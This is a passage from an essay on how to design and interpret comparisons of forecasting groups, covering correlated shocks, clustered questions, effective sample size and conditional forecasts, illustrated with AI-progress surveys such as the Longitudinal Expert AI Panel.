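Suppose B had said 45% on the sixteen questions that resolved yes and 20% on the four that resolved no. Its average forecast would still have been 40%, and its Brier score would have been 0.25, so A would still have won with 0.20. A's score is the sum of 0.04 in squared bias and 0.16 in error variance, and B's is the sum of 0.16 in squared bias and 0.09 in error variance. B would have been better at telling the questions apart, but A would have won because its average forecast was closer to the overall share of yes answers.

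The analyst can test B's ranking without estimating the shock. There are 4,845 ways to choose which four of the twenty questions resolve no, and only one matches B's four low forecasts exactly. If every arrangement were equally likely, the p-value would be 0.0002.

That calculation overstates the evidence for B, because three of the four no answers were about adoption. B may have made only one judgement about the whole topic, that firms adopt new technology slowly. A stricter test keeps the number of yes answers in each cluster fixed. This excludes the twelve questions on benchmarks, mathematics and coding, which all resolved yes and so cannot be used to test ranking. B picked the one no answer among the four compute questions and the three among the four adoption questions. Each had a one in four chance of happening by luck, so the chance of both is one in 16, a p-value of about 0.06. A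 strong shock therefore reduces the evidence about ranking as well, because it leaves fewer questions on which the outcomes differ.

One year can also provide substantial evidence about the driver itself if the groups disagreed strongly about it. Suppose a reader thinks A's 60% and B's 40% are equally likely to be the correct probability. If a single shock then makes all twenty questions resolve yes, the odds in favour of A's figure rise only to 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1. Twenty independent questions that resolved 16 yes and 4 no would raise them to about 130 to 1. If the forecasts had been 95% and 5%, the single shock would have raised the odds to 19 to 1.

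If an event happened after one forecaster gave it a 95% chance and another gave it 5%, the result would mainly discredit the 5% forecast. It would favour the 95% forecast over a 50% forecast by only 1.9 to 1. The four AI outcomes in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1 if the outcomes were independent, but only by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 if one shock decided them all.

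## How to design a comparison with more independent evidence

If one shock decided all four of the tournament's AI outcomes, no later analysis can make them strong evidence. But organisers of a new comparison can choose its questions and dates before any shock occurs. How much each choice helps depends on what makes the score gap vary.

### Periods, clusters and questions

Suppose each score gap is a long-run mean plus three independent parts. One part is common to every question in the period, one is common to the questions in a cluster, and one is specific to the question. Let s, c and u be the shares of the variance σ² that come from these parts, so that s + c + u = 1. With T periods, G clusters in each period and m questions in each cluster, the variance of the mean gap is

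σ² × [s/T + c/(TG) + u/(TGm)]

The effective sample size is 1 divided by the expression in brackets. Adding questions to each cluster shrinks only the last term. Adding clusters shrinks the last two, and adding periods shrinks every term.

With s = 0.20, c = 0.25 and u = 0.55, two questions in the same cluster have a correlation of 0.45, which matches the estimate from the running example. Two questions in different clusters have a correlation of 0.20, which is an assumption because it can't be estimated from one year's scores. For the twenty questions in one year, the sum in brackets is 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.0275 = 0.2775, which gives an effective sample size of 3.6.

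| Design | Questions | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| One year, five clusters of four | 20 | 3.6 |
| One year, five clusters of eight | 40 | 3.8 |
| One year, ten clusters of four | 40 | 4.2 |
| Two years, five clusters of four in each | 40 | 7.2 |
| Five years, four clusters of one in each | 20 | 12.5 |

With these shares, questions from a single year can never provide more evidence than 1/s, or five, independent questions. Twenty questions spread over five years provide more than three times as much evidence as twenty in one year.

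The advantage of extra years depends on s. If s were 0.05 and c were 0.40, the original design would have an effective sample size of 6.3 questions. Doubling the clusters would raise that to 9.6, and adding a second year would raise it to 12.7, so an organiser with little time might reasonably choose more clusters.

These sizes also assume that the analyst knows the shares. If σ is 0.20, a lead of 0.12 in the five-year design is 2.1 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.03. If the analyst has to estimate the variation from the five yearly averages, the same ratio is a t statistic with four degrees of freedom, and the p-value is 0.10. The design also takes four more years, so it doesn't suit anyone who has to decide soon whose forecasts to use.

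### Trends that last for several years

The formula treats the shocks in different years as independent. If shocks in neighbouring years instead have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each additional year between them, the two-year design is worth 5.3 independent questions rather than 7.2, and the five-year design is worth 7.8 rather than 12.5. If the same shock lasted all five years, the five-year design would be worth only 4.2.

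Even if AI progress stays fast, it will stop being a shock once both groups revise their forecasts each January and the organisers raise their thresholds to match. But forecasters have been slow to revise. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in late 2025 the median expert on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) expected AI to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though on a set of only 15 problems.

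The panel's forecasts of the 80% time horizon, described earlier, were also too low. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert predicted a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Together with the 2022 tournament, these surveys suggest that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI capabilities over about four years. In one exception, some forecasters expected scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, to approach 90% in 2025, and Epoch AI was puzzled that the scores didn't get closer. Still, an organiser comparing a bullish group with a cautious one would be unwise to count 2025 and 2026 as two fully independent periods.

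### Staggered dates and fresh forecasts

Staggering the resolution dates adds less evidence if the forecasters answer only once. Suppose both groups answer all twenty questions in January of the first year, and four resolve at the end of each of the next five years. A surprise in the first year changes the level of AI progress in every later year. If the score gaps respond to the total surprise since January, and the yearly surprises are independent and equally large, the design provides as much evidence as 5.2 independent questions instead of 12.5. The organisers need to collect new forecasts before each period to get the full benefit.

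They also need comparable forecasters each time. Metaculus has come close to a real multi-period design by running the same contest with new questions each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points per question in the sixth season (p = 0.935). Treating each of the six seasons as one observation gives the professionals an average lead of 9.9 points (standard error 3.3, p ≈ 0.03). This test allows for any shock within a season. But the bots improved so much that the average covers several different bot teams and is a poor guide to the current one. An organiser could get a consistent record by entering one unchanged bot every season, but that bot would soon be obsolete.

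ForecastBench tests AI systems in repeated rounds but compares them with superforecasters' results from a single round in 2024. Adding more AI rounds can't average out the luck in that one human round. Good Judgment objected to this fixed baseline.

Shorter forecasting periods let us collect more of them, but they may measure a different skill. Forecasting next month depends largely on knowing the current situation, while forecasting 2035 depends on judging which trends will last. Groups also tend to disagree less about the near future. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median forecasts for the longest task AI would manage by the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2037. The answer to the first question could hardly show which group forecasts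 better, but the second question might take a decade to resolve.

There is little evidence yet on whether short-run skill carries over to long-run questions. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a similar check on members of the public, based on 24 questions about events less than six months away. The more accurate half predicted less AI progress than the other half on 28% of 68 forecasts and more on 22%, with no significant difference on the rest. Nobody knows the long-run answers yet, so people who are good at short-run questions may still be better at long-run ones. But so far their short-run record doesn't favour either the bullish or the cautious view of AI.

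### Choosing questions that offset each other

Using questions with different drivers reduces the variance shared by all questions in a period. If half of the twenty questions depended on AI progress and half on something unrelated, the first term in the brackets would fall from 0.20 to 0.10, and one year would provide as much evidence as 5.6 independent questions. But the comparison would be less relevant, because a reader who wants to know who understands AI may not care who is better at forecasting elections.

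Truly unrelated questions about AI are also hard to find. Losses from cybercrime depend on policing, reporting habits and the size of the online economy, but experts expect AI progress to affect them too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found that the median expert expected reported American losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid, a difference of 24%. For 2031 the forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion, a difference of 52%. A question that is nearly independent of AI progress over a short horizon may therefore depend on it much more over a long one.

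Balancing the disagreements can help more than varying the drivers. Suppose that in each of the example's five clusters, A is more bullish on three questions and B on one. If the disagreements are equally large and the questions respond equally to the shocks, the period and cluster terms shrink to a quarter of their former size. One year then gives an effective sample size of 11.1 questions, nearly as large as that of the five-year design.

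To get such a set, the organisers would have to collect forecasts on a larger pool of questions and discard some before any resolve. The comparison would also be much less interesting. If A's main claim is that AI will progress faster than B thinks, a balanced set removes most of the evidence about that claim and leaves evidence about which group is better at telling questions apart.

### Asking what would happen in a fast year

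A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if something else happens. Suppose both groups in the running example think that each question has a 70% chance of resolving yes in a fast year and a 30% chance in a slow one. Group A thinks a fast year has a 75% chance, and Group B thinks it has a 25% chance. A's overall forecast for each question is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30%, or 60%, and B's is 40%. The groups make the same conditional forecasts and disagree only about how likely a fast year is, so all twenty score gaps test a single claim.

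Conditional forecasts would show, before anything resolved, whether A and B disagree only about how likely a fast year is. If so, they would give the same forecasts for a fast year, and scoring those forecasts after a fast year would produce a gap of zero on every question. If A had instead said 70% on a question, given a fast year, and B had said 50%, the gap in their scores would show who better understood the effects of fast progress. The same answers help to estimate ρ, the correlation between outcomes. If fast and slow years are equally likely, a difference of 40 percentage points between a forecaster's fast-year and slow-year forecasts implies a correlation of 0.16, which makes twenty questions worth about five independent ones.

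On some subjects, most of the disagreement would remain after this conditioning. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagreed about those effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different beliefs about the pace of progress. Conditional forecasts are more informative in a comparison on such questions than in one on benchmark scores, which depend almost entirely on the pace of progress.

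Conditional questions make surveys longer, and each condition needs its own resolution rule. The analyst can score only the forecasts whose condition came true. In its 2026 survey on risks, LEAP asked what would happen under slow and under rapid progress, so if progress turns out to be moderate, nobody can score either set. Conditional questions may also require different abilities. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists them first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasting systems, which already equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. The joint forecasts described earlier don't require defining a fast year, but twenty questions form 190 pairs, and few people would answer them all.

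### Decisions to make before the questions resolve

Organisers should publish their clusters and their main test before they know any answers. This takes little work, but it stops them from adapting the main test to a shock that nobody foresaw. On 12 June 2026, two days after LEAP's survey on risks closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. An analyst who had already put questions about regulation and company revenue in separate clusters would have to treat them as independent in the main test, although such an order could affect both. The analyst could still report revised clusters, as long as readers could see that they came later.

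Organisers can also report the result for several values of ρ. With σ = 0.20, Group A's lead of 0.12 has a p-value of 0.007 if ρ is 0, 0.05 if ρ is 0.05, 0.12 if ρ is 0.1 and 0.30 if ρ is 0.3. Readers can then see that the conclusion depends on the questions being almost unrelated. However, each group's supporters will quote the p-value that suits them. Organisers can limit this by stating in advance which value of ρ they find most plausible and why.

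### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP is a useful test of these ideas because it has much of what a good comparison needs. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans monthly surveys through 2028. The first three surveys included 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each survey has five or six questions, with detailed resolution rules and prizes for accuracy.

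The subjects range from electricity use and drug discovery to companionship and democracy. The institute also intends to repeat some questions every year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that following the same people may help to distinguish genuine updating from noise and to identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. This works only if people stay in the panel, and the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, though by only 4% between the second and third.

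The first repeated question, posed nine months after the original, was how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale of technological importance. Among people who answered both times, the average expert moved from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the difference between the groups by about half. These answers are good evidence about who changed their minds, but they can't be scored for accuracy until 2040. The smaller difference also suggests that the two groups' eventual scores may be close.

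Surveying forecasters every month doesn't by itself give each survey a separate period of evidence. Suppose LEAP asked every month of 2027 about the same benchmark score at the end of December. A surprise in November would affect all the forecasts from January to October. If each month brought an independent surprise of the same typical size, forecast errors from the start of January and the start of February would have a correlation of 0.96. Errors from the start of January and the start of July would still have a correlation of 0.71. Asking a different question each month doesn't solve the problem if the answers all depend on AI progress up to the same December.

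LEAP's early surveys often used shared resolution dates, such as the ends of 2027, 2030 and 2040. Three years of monthly surveys would produce roughly 200 questions. Suppose, generously, that fifty of them, in ten clusters, resolved at the end of each year from 2025 to 2028. If the shares used above applied and the years were independent, the 200 questions would be worth about 17 independent ones. In practice, many resolve much later, and the yearly shocks are probably related.

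Questions without reliable data have another source of dependence, because the Forecasting Research Institute plans to resolve them by asking panelists for their best estimate of the true value on the resolution date. If the whole panel is too impressed by a recent model release, that mistake could affect several answers at once, and panelists would be helping to set the answers used to score their own forecasts. Questions about panelists' later opinions can also confuse readers. After a commenter on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* explained an error in the framing of one such question, the institute revised its report.

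Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in the early surveys, but where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. The public expected less progress than the experts on roughly 70% of comparable forecasts. By 2026 the differences between experts and superforecasters were more mixed. The superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did, and gave a higher chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 (70% versus 62%). If the differences stay mixed, a common shock will have less effect on which of these two groups scores better than it did in the 2022 tournament.

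The institute's summaries of its late 2025 and spring 2026 surveys compare some median forecasts with early outcomes, but they don't score the groups against each other. Todd's informal review does, and it found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Apart from Todd's selection of forecasts, the main problem is that the ranking closely follows how much progress each group expected. A single run of faster progress than expected would produce nearly the same order, even if the experts were no better at forecasting than the superforecasters.
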